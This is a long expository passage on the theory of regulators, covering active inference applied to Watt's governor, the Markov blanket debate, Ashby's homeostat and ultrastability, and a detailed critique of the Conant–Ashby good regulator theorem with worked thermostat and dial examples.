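The estimate that makes F smallest is 18.4 °C, closer to the thermometer reading because the thermometer is more reliable. In active inference, adjusting the estimate is perception. Action, such as turning on the heating, can reduce F further by changing the reading. If the person were almost certain of 20 °C, the estimate would hardly move, and heating the room would be the only effective way to reduce F. On this theory, a goal is a prediction held so firmly that the organism changes the world to fit it.

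Baltieri and colleagues applied the same method to Watt's governor. They treated it as an agent that observes the angle of its own arms, and they wrote down a generative model for it:

ψ = x + z

x′ = −α(x − ψ₀) + w.

The first line makes the observed angle equal to a hidden state of the engine, x, plus noise, z. In the second line, x returns to a target angle ψ₀ at a rate α, apart from random fluctuations w. With μ as the estimate of x, and μ′ as the estimate of its rate of change, the free energy is

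F = ½[π_z(ψ − μ)² + π_w(μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀))² − ln(π_z π_w)].

The first squared error measures how far the observed angle is from the estimate, and the second measures how far the estimated motion is from the motion the model predicts. The precisions π_z and π_w weight the two errors, and the final term is constant as long as the precisions are.

Two assumptions then recover the engine's behaviour. The first is that α is very large, so the estimate goes almost at once to ψ₀ and stays there. Perception drops out, and only action is left to reduce the error, at a rate proportional to −π_z(ψ − ψ₀). The second assumption fixes the constants. Baltieri and colleagues set the learning rate to 1, the effect of action on the angle to sin ψ₀, and the precision π_z to k/I. The result is

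da/dt = −(k/I) sin ψ₀ (ψ − ψ₀),

where a is the action. This is exactly how the engine's speed changes near equilibrium according to the ordinary equations.

Baltieri and colleagues got the exact match by choosing the constants to produce it, and the precision they chose has little to do with sensing. It depends on I, the flywheel's moment of inertia. If an engineer doubled I, the governor's "observation" of its own arms would become half as reliable, although nothing about the arms or the spindle had changed. Baltieri and colleagues concluded that looking for the generative model inside the governor is a category mistake, like saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron before it moves. The noise and the convergence rate belong to an observer's description, under which the governor behaves as if it were making inferences. They also noted that one could swap the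 roles and treat the engine as an agent controlling its observations of the governor.

### When almost anything can be said to predict

The same description fits things that do not regulate. With its heater off, the house from the thermostat example cools at dT/dt = −0.2(T − T_out). T would change at the same rate if the house were reducing the quantity ½ × 0.2 × (T − T_out)² by the steepest route. One could therefore say that the house "predicts" the outdoor temperature and cools until its prediction comes true, and the same could be said of a cup of tea cooling to room temperature.

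Baltieri and colleagues accept that virtually any system may be described this way, and for that reason they doubt how much the theory explains about cognition. They still value active inference as a mathematical language that connects results from control theory, psychology and biology. But evidence that a brain's activity is consistent with reducing prediction errors does not show that the brain contains a generative model, because the governor's activity is also consistent with reducing them.

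*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes between being a model and having one. For an outside observer, a governor can be a model of its environment, but it does not have a model that it uses to make inferences. Some nervous systems may have such a model. The commentary proposes that the claim that a system has a model is warranted if it leads to new predictions that can be checked.

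An engineer could try the test on a governor by disconnecting its spindle from the engine. The arms will drop and the valve will open fully, whatever the load, as the ordinary equations imply. But a person crossing a familiar room when the lights go out will probably still steer around the table. The hypothesis that the person has a model of the room predicts this, and also predicts a collision if someone has moved the table.

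### Markov blankets

The free-energy literature also offers a way to draw the line between a system and its surroundings. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates others statistically, so that once their values are known, the variables on one side give no further information about those on the other. In the governor, the arm angle separates the spindle's speed from the valve's opening, because anyone who knows the angle learns nothing more about the opening from the speed. If such blankets marked real boundaries, they might settle where a regulator stops and its environment begins, which Conant and Ashby left to the observer.

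*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) criticises this use of the idea. According to a summary of the same title by Baltieri (2021), a co-author, the paper distinguishes two kinds of blanket. "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, are a technical tool for working with statistical models. "Friston blankets", named after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, are supposed to be the actual boundaries of agents. If a modeller of the governor leaves out the arm angle and links the spindle's speed directly to the valve, the blanket between them disappears, but the engine still has its arms. A blanket in a model is therefore evidence of a boundary in the world only if there is independent reason to think the model has the right variables.

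The paper drew more than thirty commentaries. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, challenged its view of Markov blankets and defended a more realist one. Others thought its criticism did not go far enough. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that Friston blankets would not serve their intended purpose even if accepted as a theoretical construct. *There is no “inference within a model”* rejects even the more modest programme of using them as a modelling tool without claiming that they are real. It adds that neither kind of blanket can settle whether the mind extends beyond the head.

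*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) raises a different objection, based on the distinction between observing and intervening. To learn which changes its actions cause and which would have happened anyway, an agent needs to represent its own boundary as well as the world. A mill engineer whose engine slows down may need to know whether the throttle has closed or someone has connected another loom. The governor's arms sink in the same way in both cases, and it can regulate the engine without representing the boundary that an observer might draw around it.

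## Ashby's homeostat, a machine that changes itself until it is stable

A thermostat or a governor works only if someone has connected it the right way round. Suppose an electrician wires the thermostat in the heated house backwards, so that its contacts close when the strip is warm. When it is 5 °C outdoors, the house will end up near 35 °C if the heater was on at the start and near 5 °C if it was off, and the thermostat will do nothing to correct this. The homeostat, which Ashby finished in March 1948 at Barnwood House, a psychiatric hospital in Gloucester, could recover from this kind of mistake. When its connections made it unstable, it kept switching to others until it was stable.

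Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot, which keeps an aeroplane level by moving the flaps that make it roll. If a mechanic connects an ordinary autopilot to the flaps in reverse, it will increase any slight roll and keep increasing it. A homeostat connected the same way would also increase the roll at first. But the growing roll would make the homeostat change its own connections until they brought the plane level again, provided the plane had enough height left.

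### Essential variables and ultrastability

Ashby wanted to explain how a brain can be a machine and still learn to behave better. His standard example was a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may walk into the fire, spit at it or stalk it like a mouse. An experienced cat sits at a comfortable distance and moves when the fire flares up or burns low. Ashby was puzzled that no neuron's activity is correct by itself. For example, an engine driver who crosses to the other side of the cab has to push the throttle where he used to pull it, so the nerve impulses that used to stop the train now speed it up.

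Ashby called behaviour adaptive if it keeps an animal's essential variables within the limits that the animal can survive. These variables are closely tied to survival and to one another, so a large change in one eventually leads to large changes in the rest. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he will soon die. The cat's behaviour near the fire is adaptive by this standard, unlike the kitten's, because it keeps the temperature of the cat's skin within limits.

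Ashby supposed that the nervous system contains parts that stay constant for a while and then jump to a new value, as a fuse does when it blows. Each combination of values makes the animal behave differently. When an essential variable gets close to its limit, some of these parts jump and the behaviour changes. If the new behaviour also drives the variable towards its limit, parts jump again. The jumps stop only when the animal's behaviour keeps its essential variables away from their limits. Ashby called a system like this ultrastable, meaning that it changes its own parameters until it finds a stable arrangement.

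The heated house would be ultrastable with just one more switch, one that swaps the thermostat's wires each time the strip's temperature leaves the range from 15 to 25 °C. If the wires are the wrong way round and the heater is on at 20 °C, the house will take about two hours to reach 25 °C. The switch then swaps the wires and the heater goes off. About an hour and a half later the house is down to 19.5 °C, and from then on the thermostat works normally.

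### Four needles and four switches

Haug (2016), in *The Thinking Machine*, dates the first entry about the homeostat in Ashby's notebooks to November 1946. Ashby built the machine from military surplus parts, as four identical units. Each unit works as follows:

1. A pivoted magnet on top of the unit serves as a needle.
2. A wire on the needle dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end. It picks up a voltage that depends on which way the needle points.
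3. The voltage controls a valve (a vacuum tube), which puts out a current proportional to the needle's distance from the centre.
4. The current flows to coils beside the needles of the other three units, and pushes those needles one way or the other. It can also flow back to the unit's own needle.

Each current reaches a coil through a reversing switch, which sets its direction, and a variable resistor, which sets its strength. Ashby could adjust these by hand or send the current through a uniselector, a rotary switch whose 25 positions he had filled with settings from a published table of random numbers. The four uniselectors allow 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Trying each once, at one every two and a half seconds, would take eleven days.

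The machine has a fast loop and a slow loop. In the fast loop, the needles and currents continually affect one another. A needle pushed aside returns to the centre if the settings are suitable; otherwise the needles swing away faster and faster. The slow loop starts when a needle is about 45 degrees from the centre. A relay then closes, and that unit's uniselector steps to a new position every two or three seconds until the needle comes back. *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments*, a 2025 paper on computer memories, calls the homeostat a "two-clock machine" because of these two loops.

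Two simplified units are enough to show why a setting can be right in one machine and wrong in another. Let x₁ and x₂ be the distances of their needles from the centre, and suppose that

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + a x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + b x₁.

The terms −x₁ and −x₂ pull each needle back towards the centre. The setting a is the effect of the second unit on the first, and b is the effect of the first on the second. The pair is stable exactly when the product ab is less than 1. If a is 2 and b is −2, the product is −4 and the needles return to the centre. If someone reverses the first connection, a becomes −2, the product becomes 4 and the needles move further and further from the centre. To restore stability, a uniselector has to change b to a value above −0.5.

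A uniselector stops at the first setting that makes the system stable, even if it is a poor one. With a = −2, setting b to −0.4 gives stability, but deviations die away only about a tenth as fast as they would with b = 2.

### Reversals, a glass fibre and a punishment

Ashby began with a single unit connected to itself and reversed the connection by hand. The needle ran past its limit, the uniselector stepped once, and the new setting happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth brought the needle back.

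In the next experiment, Ashby connected two units in both directions. He controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand, and a uniselector controlled the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. At first, pushing the needle of unit 2 up made the needle of unit 1 go up too. Ashby then reversed the connection he controlled, which made the pair unstable, and the uniselector stepped to a new setting. This setting made the pair stable again by reversing the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, so pushing the needle of unit 2 up now made the needle of unit 1 go down.

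Ashby compared this to operations on animals. Marina had detached two of the muscles that turn a monkey's eye and reattached them the wrong way round. After the wound healed, the monkey's eyes still moved together. Ashby thought that ultrastability could explain this if losing binocular vision disturbed the brain enough to set off changes in it. But he acknowledged that there was almost no direct evidence that parts of living animals jump in this way.

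He also tested the machine with complications he thought of only after building it. In one test, he joined two needles with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together. This made the machine unstable, and the uniselectors stepped until it was stable again. When he gently removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

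In his experiment on training, Ashby acted as the trainer. He connected three units and decided that whenever he pushed the first needle, the second should move the opposite way. If it moved the same way, he punished the machine by forcing the third needle past its limit, which made a uniselector step. The second needle moved the wrong way on the first two tests, so he punished the machine each time. It moved the right way on the next three. Ashby's rule connected the second needle's movements to the third needle's limit, so any setting that produced the wrong response was also unstable. The word "punished" here doesn't imply pain.

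Another experiment produced something like habituation, the tendency of animals to respond less and less to a repeated stimulus. Ashby kept pushing the first needle through the same angle. The uniselector kept stepping as long as this made the second needle swing past its limit. After four steps it reached a setting that passed on only a small part of the push, and from then on the second needle hardly moved. Large responses tend to destroy the conditions that produced them, so the small ones last. Ashby suggested that the same thing may happen when a snail stops withdrawing into its shell as someone keeps tapping its support.

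He published these results as recordings of individual runs, which show that the homeostat can do these things but not how reliably or quickly.

### How long a blind search takes

The homeostat needed only a few steps in these runs because it had so few parts. Ashby worked out what would happen to a larger machine. Suppose that each setting has one chance in ten of being stable in any given environment, and that the search takes one second on average. To find a single setting that is stable in N different environments, the machine needs on average

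t = 10ᴺ/10 seconds.

Three environments take 100 seconds, but twenty take about 3 billion centuries.

The number of variables has a similar effect. Suppose each of N variables has a probability p of becoming stable in any one second. The time until all of them are stable depends on whether some can settle before others.

| How the variables can settle | Average time | With N = 1,000 and p = ½ |
|---|---|---|
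| Only all in the same second | 1/pᴺ | About 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another | N/p | About 33 minutes |
| Each independently of the rest | Depends on the slowest | About 11 seconds |

(Ashby's book gives about 8 minutes and half a second for the last two because he multiplied by p instead of dividing. He also based the last figure on the time a single variable takes, but the slowest of a thousand takes longer.) Ashby put the number of nerve cells in the human brain at 10 billion. He concluded that if people worked like large homeostats, they would wait forever for one setting that gave them all their adult abilities at once. But children grow into competent adults in about twenty years.

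Dividing the machine into completely separate parts would solve the problem of time, but the parts could not share anything or work together. Ashby cited an experiment in which the zoologist Parker fed a sea anemone pieces of meat and pieces of filter paper soaked in meat juice, always on the same side of its mouth. After eight or ten trials, the anemone took only the meat. When Parker switched to the other side, the anemone accepted the paper and had to learn again from the start.

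Ashby proposed something in between, which he called a multistable system. It consists of many ultrastable systems joined by variables that stay constant most of the time. While the variables between two systems are constant, neither can affect the other, so one can change its settings without disturbing the stability the other has reached. When those variables start to change, the two systems have to find settings that keep both stable. Similarly, a learner driver on an empty, level road can practise steering without thinking about the gears, but a sharp corner requires steering, slowing down and changing gear together.

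Ashby tested a small version with three units. He placed bars in the troughs so that unit 1 interacted with unit 2 when its needle was on one side of the centre, and with unit 3 when it was on the other. The uniselector first reached a setting that was stable with unit 2 but not with unit 3, and then one that was stable with unit 3 but not with unit 2. The fourth new setting was stable with both. Because one setting had to suit both units, the search would again become very long if there were many of them. Ashby's remedy works only to the extent that the environment divides into parts, and he said some environments are probably too complex for anything to adapt to.

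Ashby imagined a mobile homeostat that would keep moving until it reached a bright place. Putting a red or green filter over its light sensor would make it settle only in places of that colour, so its goal could be changed without changing its wiring. Battle (2014), in *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, simulated a robot controlled by a homeostat that followed Ashby's original design. The simulated homeostat took longer to reach equilibrium when it had more units, and less time when the units had fewer connections between them. Both results are in the direction that Ashby's calculation predicts. They support his account of homeostats, but not his claim that brains work this way.

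### Claims for the machine, and objections

In 1952, Ashby hoped that ultrastability might explain "even the adaptiveness of Man". He had already speculated, in a 1948 article, that a perfected homeostat might one day play chess better than its designer. According to Haug, he regarded the machine's return to equilibrium as equivalent to the brain's capacity to learn. He also thought of himself as following Darwin, because the homeostat shows how random changes can lead to something that looks purposeful.

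Ashby argued that living organisms must be ultrastable. If a pharmacologist finds that a drug slows a frog's heart in every test on one day and speeds it up in every test the next morning, something must have changed overnight. It must also have stayed constant during each set of tests, or the results would have varied. Ashby concluded that anything that behaves regularly in one way and then regularly in another must contain a part that stays constant for a time and then changes abruptly.

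This is a good argument for a lasting change inside the organism. It doesn't show that such changes are random, or that they happen only when an essential variable is in danger. To reach those conclusions, Ashby had to add the premise that animals learn by trial and error, and that each trial differs from the last but is no more likely to succeed.

One of his own examples casts doubt on this premise. Stentor is a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. When the zoologist Jennings released a cloud of coloured grains over it, it first bent to one side. If the grains kept coming, it briefly reversed the beating of its hairs to drive them away, then contracted into its tube, and finally abandoned the tube and swam off. Jennings reported that Stentor usually bends before reversing its hairs, and does both before contracting, which stops it from feeding. It therefore tends to start with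 mild responses and leave the more disruptive ones until later, whereas the order of the settings on a uniselector came from a table of random numbers.

Ashby conceded that animals usually improve by degrees, as a puppy gets steadier on its legs from day to day, while a homeostat fails completely until it succeeds completely. A defender of Ashby's account could give up the jumps and keep the rest of it. In lecture slides on ultrastability, Di Paolo (2006) describes jumps as only one way essential variables could change an organism's parameters.

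The machine was briefly famous. Norbert Wiener called Ashby's idea "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day", as Haug reports, and in 1949 Time magazine described the homeostat as the closest thing to a synthetic brain yet designed. Ashby presented it to the leading cyberneticians in 1952, at a Macy conference in the United States. When Alan Turing heard of Ashby's plans for the machine, he had written to suggest that Ashby simulate it instead, on the computer that Turing was designing.

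An obvious objection to calling the homeostat a brain is that it only ever comes to rest, with its needles staying in the centre until something disturbs it. Ashby answered that only the variables are at rest. When a governor holds an engine steady, the engine is still running, and an antelope may have to search a wide plain for a river to keep the water in its blood constant. He is right that stability can require a lot of activity, but it is harder to see how he would explain why a warm, well-fed cat goes out to explore.

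A more technical objection is to Ashby's general law, stated at the end of the 1960 edition of his book, that every isolated system whose present state determines its next one goes towards equilibrium. The online essay *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* points out that this is an overstatement, because some chaotic systems wander through almost all the states open to them and never settle. It suggests replacing equilibrium with the modern idea of an attractor, a set of states that a system ends up in, which may be a cycle or something more complicated. The objection doesn't apply to the homeostat, because the water in its troughs damps the needles.

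### Compared with a thermostat

The homeostat's advantage over a thermostat is that nobody needs to know in advance how to connect it. Ashby estimated that an engineer would have to adjust at least a thousand parameters to make an ordinary system of a thousand variables stable, but could make it ultrastable by specifying about six things. One of these is where the limits lie, so the designer still decides what counts as success.

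*Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) interprets Ashby's ultrastability as showing that systems reorganise themselves to preserve norms of their own. That is plausible for a fungus, which dies if certain quantities leave their limits. But when a homeostat's needle passes 45 degrees, the only effect is that a relay closes, and Ashby put the relay there. Jonas' objection to the torpedo, that its goal belongs to a larger system, also applies to the homeostat.

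The homeostat comes closer than a thermostat to meeting Dretske's condition for belief, that a system acquire the functions of its parts by learning. After a reversal, a uniselector keeps a connection because of what the connection does, not because Ashby chose it. But he chose the limits, so the function may still come indirectly from him.

The slow loop adds little against some of the faults described earlier. Suppose a lamp warms the strip of the ultrastable thermostat by 4 degrees. The house stays at about 16 °C, but the strip stays close to 20, so the switch never swaps the wires. If someone cuts the wires to the heater, the strip leaves its range after about two hours and the switch swaps the wires, but no setting can warm the house.

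Ashby freely admitted failures like these, and he argued that living things fail in the same ways. Animals spit out strychnine because it is bitter, but they have no defence against a tasteless poison. He also cited a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Her mother had several times smelled burning flesh and found her leaning calmly against a hot stove.

In other respects the homeostat performs worse than almost any animal. Ashby noted that if it settles in a second environment and then returns to the first, it has to start again. A child who learns two times three does not forget two times two. The homeostat also can't avoid a danger that gives no gradual warning. If some position of the needles released a powerful spring, the machine would move into that position as readily as into any other. Both its loops make corrections only after a deviation, which is the kind of feedback that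 Conant and Ashby later called inferior. According to *Mortal Computation* (2023), later versions of the machine had some ability to anticipate.

*Mortal Computation* also describes the original homeostat as having an internal model of control, even though the parts that select its settings have no knowledge of what they control. This is partly right, because a setting carries some information about the rest of the machine. In the two simplified units, for example, if b has settled at 1.5, an observer can tell that a is not 2, because that pair would be unstable. But the information is limited, since b = 0.2 would be stable whether a was 2 or −2. Whether such a loose match counts as a model depends on what one requires of models, and Ashby himself required very little in his theorem of 1970. The heating controller that works out when to start uses a figure for the leak to calculate how the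 house's temperature would change. The homeostat has no such figure for its connections, and it can test a setting only by switching to it and letting the needles move.

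## The Conant–Ashby theorem that every good regulator must be a model

By 1970, engineers and scientists were modelling many of the systems they hoped to control, including the air traffic around New York and the hormones of pregnant sheep. Nobody had shown that a good regulator needs a model, so a designer could worry that some other method would have been better. Conant and Ashby wanted to end this "nagging fear". They also wanted to prove that the brain models its surroundings, which others had suggested only as a possibility. Their theorem follows from its assumptions, but it establishes much less than the paper's title claims.

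### Requisite variety in bits

Ashby's law of requisite variety had already connected regulation with information. In its simplest form the law counts outcomes: a cyclist who has two leans and faces eight kinds of gust is left with at least four. One can also state the law in bits. Suppose, as before, that different disturbances always lead to different outcomes if the response stays the same. Whatever the response fails to take into account about the disturbance then shows up in the outcome, so

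H(Z) ≥ H(D) − I(R; D).

H(Z) is the entropy of the outcome, H(D) is the entropy of the disturbance, and I(R; D) is how many bits of information the response carries about the disturbance. Eight equally likely gusts have an entropy of 3 bits. A choice between two leans carries at most 1 bit, so at least 2 bits remain, which is the entropy of four equally likely outcomes.

A regulator may fall short because it can't sense enough or because it can't do enough. Ashby gave the examples of a driver who can't see clearly through a wet windscreen and a rudder that is stuck. Both make I(R; D) smaller. In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), he related the law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, about how much error a correction channel can remove. A correction channel carries extra information that lets someone repair a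 garbled message. A regulator similarly corrects the effects of a disturbance, but only as far as its information allows.

The law sets a limit on regulators but does not show how to reach it. A rider who leans left or right at random uses both leans, but they carry no information about the wind. The 1970 theorem concerns how the best possible regulator chooses its actions.

### The statement and its assumptions

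Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulators choose their action as a function of the system's state:

r = h(s).

A function gives exactly one action for each state, though it may give the same action for several states. The cyclist's rule of leaning towards the wind is such a function. In Conant and Ashby's words, the regulator's actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping".

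The proof depends on six assumptions:

- The state and the action together determine the outcome, by a fixed rule ψ.
- Each state has a fixed probability, which the regulator's choices do not affect.
- The regulator's action can depend on the state in any way, and can be partly random. Mathematically, a regulator is just a table of probabilities p(r|s), one for each action in each state.
- Success means minimal entropy of the outcome.
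- All optimal regulators produce the same probabilities for the outcomes.
- A regulator that never chooses at random is simpler than one that does.

Conant and Ashby relaxed the second assumption a little. If the probabilities of the states change slowly, the theorem holds for any period in which they stay roughly the same, and the best function h changes from one period to the next.

### The proof

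The proof uses one property of entropy. Take two outcomes with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and move a little probability from the second to the first. The entropy changes at a rate of log₂(p₂/p₁) bits per unit of probability moved, which is negative whenever p₁ is larger than p₂. Making two probabilities more unequal therefore always lowers the entropy. The rest takes five steps:

1. Take any optimal regulator. Suppose that in some state s it sometimes takes action r₁, which leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes takes action r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂.
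2. Suppose that z₁ is at least as probable overall as z₂. (If it isn't, swap their names.) Now change the regulator so that in state s it takes r₁ slightly more often and r₂ slightly less often.
3. The change makes the two outcomes more unequal in probability, so the entropy falls. But the regulator was already optimal, so this is a contradiction. An optimal regulator must therefore produce a single outcome in each state. This is the lemma, which Conant and Ashby call the heart of the proof.
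4. The regulator may still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome. In each state, pick one of these actions and have the regulator always take it. The outcomes stay the same, so the new regulator is also optimal.
5. The new regulator takes exactly one action in each state. Its action is therefore a function of the state, and since it never chooses at random, it counts as one of the simplest.

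None of these steps concerns how the regulator works inside. Conant and Ashby concluded that, in practice, anyone looking for the best regulator need only search among the functions from states to actions.

### A system with three states

In a simple example, a dial has three positions, 0, 1 and 2. A disturbance sets it to 0 half the time, to 1 a quarter of the time and to 2 a quarter of the time. The regulator detects this position (the state) and turns the dial forward some number of places (the action). The dial returns to 0 after 2, so the outcome is the state plus the action, modulo 3. The table gives the outcomes for four regulators.

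| State | Does nothing | Turns by minus the state | Turns by 1 minus the state | Turns by the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (probability ½) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (probability ¼) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 (probability ¼) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy of the outcome | 1.5 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1.5 bits |

The second regulator always returns the dial to 0, so it is optimal. Making it less reliable illustrates the lemma. If it turns the dial one place too far in a fifth of the cases where the state is 0, the dial ends at 0 nine times in ten and at 1 otherwise, which gives an entropy of about 0.47 bits. Any reduction in these mistakes lowers the entropy, which reaches zero when they stop.

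The third regulator always leaves the dial at 1, and another that turned it by 2 minus the state would always leave it at 2. Both are as good as the second by the entropy measure. If 0 is the right position, they reliably hold the wrong value. The same can happen in the heated house. Replace the thermostat with a controller that measures the outdoor temperature and can set the heater anywhere between 0 and 3 kW. An output of

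u = 0.1(20 − T_out) kilowatts

exactly balances the leak at 20 °C, and it comes to 1.5 kW when it is 5 °C outdoors. If an installer types 15 instead of 20, the house will settle at 15 °C and stay there just as steadily.

The dial also violates the fifth assumption, because the optimal regulators produce three different distributions of outcomes. This barely affects the theorem, since the five steps apply to each optimal regulator separately. Conant and Ashby said that allowing for this would complicate the proof without changing anything essential. The violation matters more to someone building a regulator, because the theorem gives no reason to prefer the optimal regulator that holds the right value.

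### Rubbish in the streets

The researcher John Wentworth regarded entropy as an unfamiliar but acceptable measure of success, though in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) he preferred to maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A commenter on the piece thought the use of entropy was a serious flaw. The commenter imagined a town where the streets tend to fill with rubbish and efforts to clean them sometimes fail. A regulator that does nothing reliably leaves the streets dirty, so it minimises entropy and counts as good.

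The example can be made to fit the theorem's assumptions exactly. Suppose sweeping keeps the streets clean in calm weeks but not in windy ones, and one week in five is windy. Sweeping every week gives clean streets 80% of the time and an entropy of about 0.72 bits. Never sweeping gives an entropy of zero, because the streets are dirty every week.

Another commenter replied that "regulator" here means something that makes outcomes regular, and that Conant and Ashby never claimed that low entropy means good results. That is a fair reading of their definition, but it fits less well with the paper's opening, which defines good regulation by a set of good outcomes and in which the hunter's goal is to hit the pheasant. Wentworth suggested that one could define the outcome so that bad results came with more random coin flips, and hence more entropy. He agreed that the 1970 proof would not cover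 this, because state and action would no longer determine the outcome.

### What "model" means in the proof

Wentworth called the paper's title and summary perhaps "the most misleading" he had ever seen in mathematics. Modeling a system ordinarily means reconstructing its variables or structure from some information about it. Conant and Ashby even claim in the summary of their 1970 paper that the regulator will be isomorphic with the system, which normally means that the states of the two match one to one, with the relations between them preserved. But their proof provides only a function from states to actions.

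Conant and Ashby worked through several formal definitions of isomorphism, each looser than the last or different from it. They remarked that one could "make practically any assertion one likes", including their own title, and then adjust the definitions to make it true. They still believed their case was worth stating.

Under this definition, a model can be constant. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024), the philosopher Imran Thobani gives the example of putting a golf ball on ground that slopes so that the ball goes into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest optimal regulator keeps the putter at one arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees. That angle is a function of the hole's position, because a constant is a function of anything, but Thobani points out that it doesn't model the hole's position in any interesting sense. Similarly, if tree bark kept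 the wood beneath it in the same condition whatever the weather, its single unchanging state would count as a model of the weather.

The law of requisite variety rests on a condition that excludes these cases: under any given action, different states must lead to different outcomes. To hold the outcome constant, a regulator must then take a different action in every state, so an observer can work out the state from the action. The dial meets this condition, as does the house with the outdoor sensor, where the outdoor temperature is always 20 − 10u. Under this condition the title is closer to the truth, although the controller still contains nothing about how the weather changes from hour to hour.

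A regulator can copy the state perfectly and still regulate badly. The regulator in the last column of the table turns the dial by exactly the number it reads, so its action matches the state one to one, but it does no better than the regulator that does nothing.

### Regulators that choose at random

The word "every" in the title is also too strong. Suppose the dial's regulator can turn it three places, which brings it back to where it started. In state 0 the regulator could toss a coin to choose between turning the dial zero places and turning it three. The dial would end at 0 either way, so the regulator would be optimal, but its action would not be a function of the state. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that such regulators exist and called them "unnecessarily complex". Thobani concludes that the proof shows only that a system with a good regulator has at least one whose actions are a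 function of the state.

He also doubts that the regulator with the least randomness is the simplest in any practical sense, because parts that respond exactly the same way every time may take more work to build than noisy ones. Ashby gave some support to this doubt in 1956, when he wrote that a machine that wanders at random towards its goal has "the advantage of being easily designed". He gave the homeostat as an example.

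This is a problem for the title more than for the theorem, because anyone can define "simplest" as "least random". But it becomes a problem for the theorem when someone applies it to an animal, because there is no evident reason why evolution would remove harmless randomness, and removing it may have drawbacks.

### A regulator that already knows the state

Wentworth's main complaint was that Conant and Ashby changed the problem partway through. In their first diagram, the disturbance acts separately on the system and the regulator, so the regulator has to respond to whatever it can sense of the disturbance. But the table p(r|s) in their proof lets the action depend directly on the state, as if the regulator could see all of it, and they do not mention the change. A regulator that passes on the state it receives would count as a model, although it has reconstructed nothing.

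A small change makes the result less empty. Suppose the regulator receives some input x, such as the bending of trees, from which the state could in principle be worked out exactly. Wentworth says the proof still works. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves like one that works out the state from x, discards x, and acts on the state alone.

But behaving like such a regulator is different from being one. Two cyclists might lean identically in every wind, though one looks at the trees, estimates the force of the gust and calculates how far to lean, while the other has memorised which lean goes with which movement of the branches. The theorem applies to both, so it can't be evidence that either estimates the force of the wind. Wentworth went on to give conditions under which a regulator must store information about the state, and Harwood, in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*,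 proved a version for regulators that minimise entropy despite imperfect knowledge.

### Why the flaws took so long to surface

The theorem had received 1,317 citations by 2021, but few people seem to have checked it closely. The mathematician John Baez tried in 2016 and got stuck. He complained that the paper uses basic notation in unusual ways and does not clearly state its hypotheses or its conclusion, and he ended up stating his own guess at the core of the theorem. Someone asked for a rigorous proof on a mathematical question-and-answer site, and nobody replied.

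One formula that gave Baez trouble was the paper's definition of a good regulator, ρ ⊂ [ψ⁻¹(G)]φ. A reply to him, *Homunculomorphisms • 1* (2016), interprets it using the tables with which Ashby presented regulation as a game in his 1956 book. For the cyclist's table of gusts and leans, this means keeping only the cells in which the rider stays upright and requiring the rider to answer each gust with one of the leans that remain for it. This makes good sense, but the set of good outcomes, G, plays no part in the proof. Without this material, the proof is a short argument about three random variables, for the state, the action and the outcome. Harwood presents the original theorem in this form.

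### Thermostats and other error-controlled regulators

Conant and Ashby called error-controlled regulation "inferior" because it always leaves some variation in the outcome. Ashby had illustrated this in 1956 with a water bath whose thermostat cannot prepare for someone about to put a cold flask into the bath.

If such a regulator succeeded completely, the outcome would never vary, so it would carry no information about the disturbances and the regulator would have nothing to respond to. In the heated house, a strip that stayed at exactly 20 °C would never bend, so the heater would never switch on or off.

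This argument depends on the regulator reading the outcome. The dial's regulator reads the state before the outcome is settled, and it does reach zero. Conant and Ashby's own diagram of error control is closer to the dial, because the information travels from the disturbance through the system to the regulator. Their verdict is therefore right for a thermostat, which senses the temperature it regulates, but not for every regulator that gets its information through the system.

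In the heated house, when it is 5 °C outdoors, the thermostat's room spends about equal time at every temperature between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. Sorted into tenths of a degree, the readings have an entropy of about 3.3 bits. The controller with the outdoor sensor holds the room at 20 °C, so the entropy is zero.

But "inferior" holds only while the controller's assumptions about the house are correct. Suppose that the window frames warp, so that the leak rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The controller still supplies 1.5 kW when it is 5 °C outdoors, and the house cools to 15 °C. The thermostat has no figure for the leak, so nothing in it goes out of date. It runs the heater for about 75% of the time and keeps the house near 20 °C. (Control engineers later worked out when a feedback controller can cancel a steady disturbance completely once it has settled.)

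Conant and Ashby claimed that their theorem also covers error-controlled regulators. In a sense it does, but it adds little. At 20 °C the household thermostat may be on or off, so its action is not a function of the room's temperature alone. But Conant and Ashby let variables depend on the past, so the state can include the switching temperature the room last reached, which makes the action a function of the state. The manufacturer already ensured this by putting the strip in the circuit. Wentworth makes the same point in his replies to commenters, saying that the theorem is trivial for feedback control.

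The second assumption raises another difficulty. It requires the probabilities of the states to be independent of what the regulator does, which is reasonable for a single act of regulation, such as one turn of the dial. But a thermostat's heating changes the temperature it senses next, so over a whole day the probabilities depend on the thermostat.

### Must the brain model its environment?

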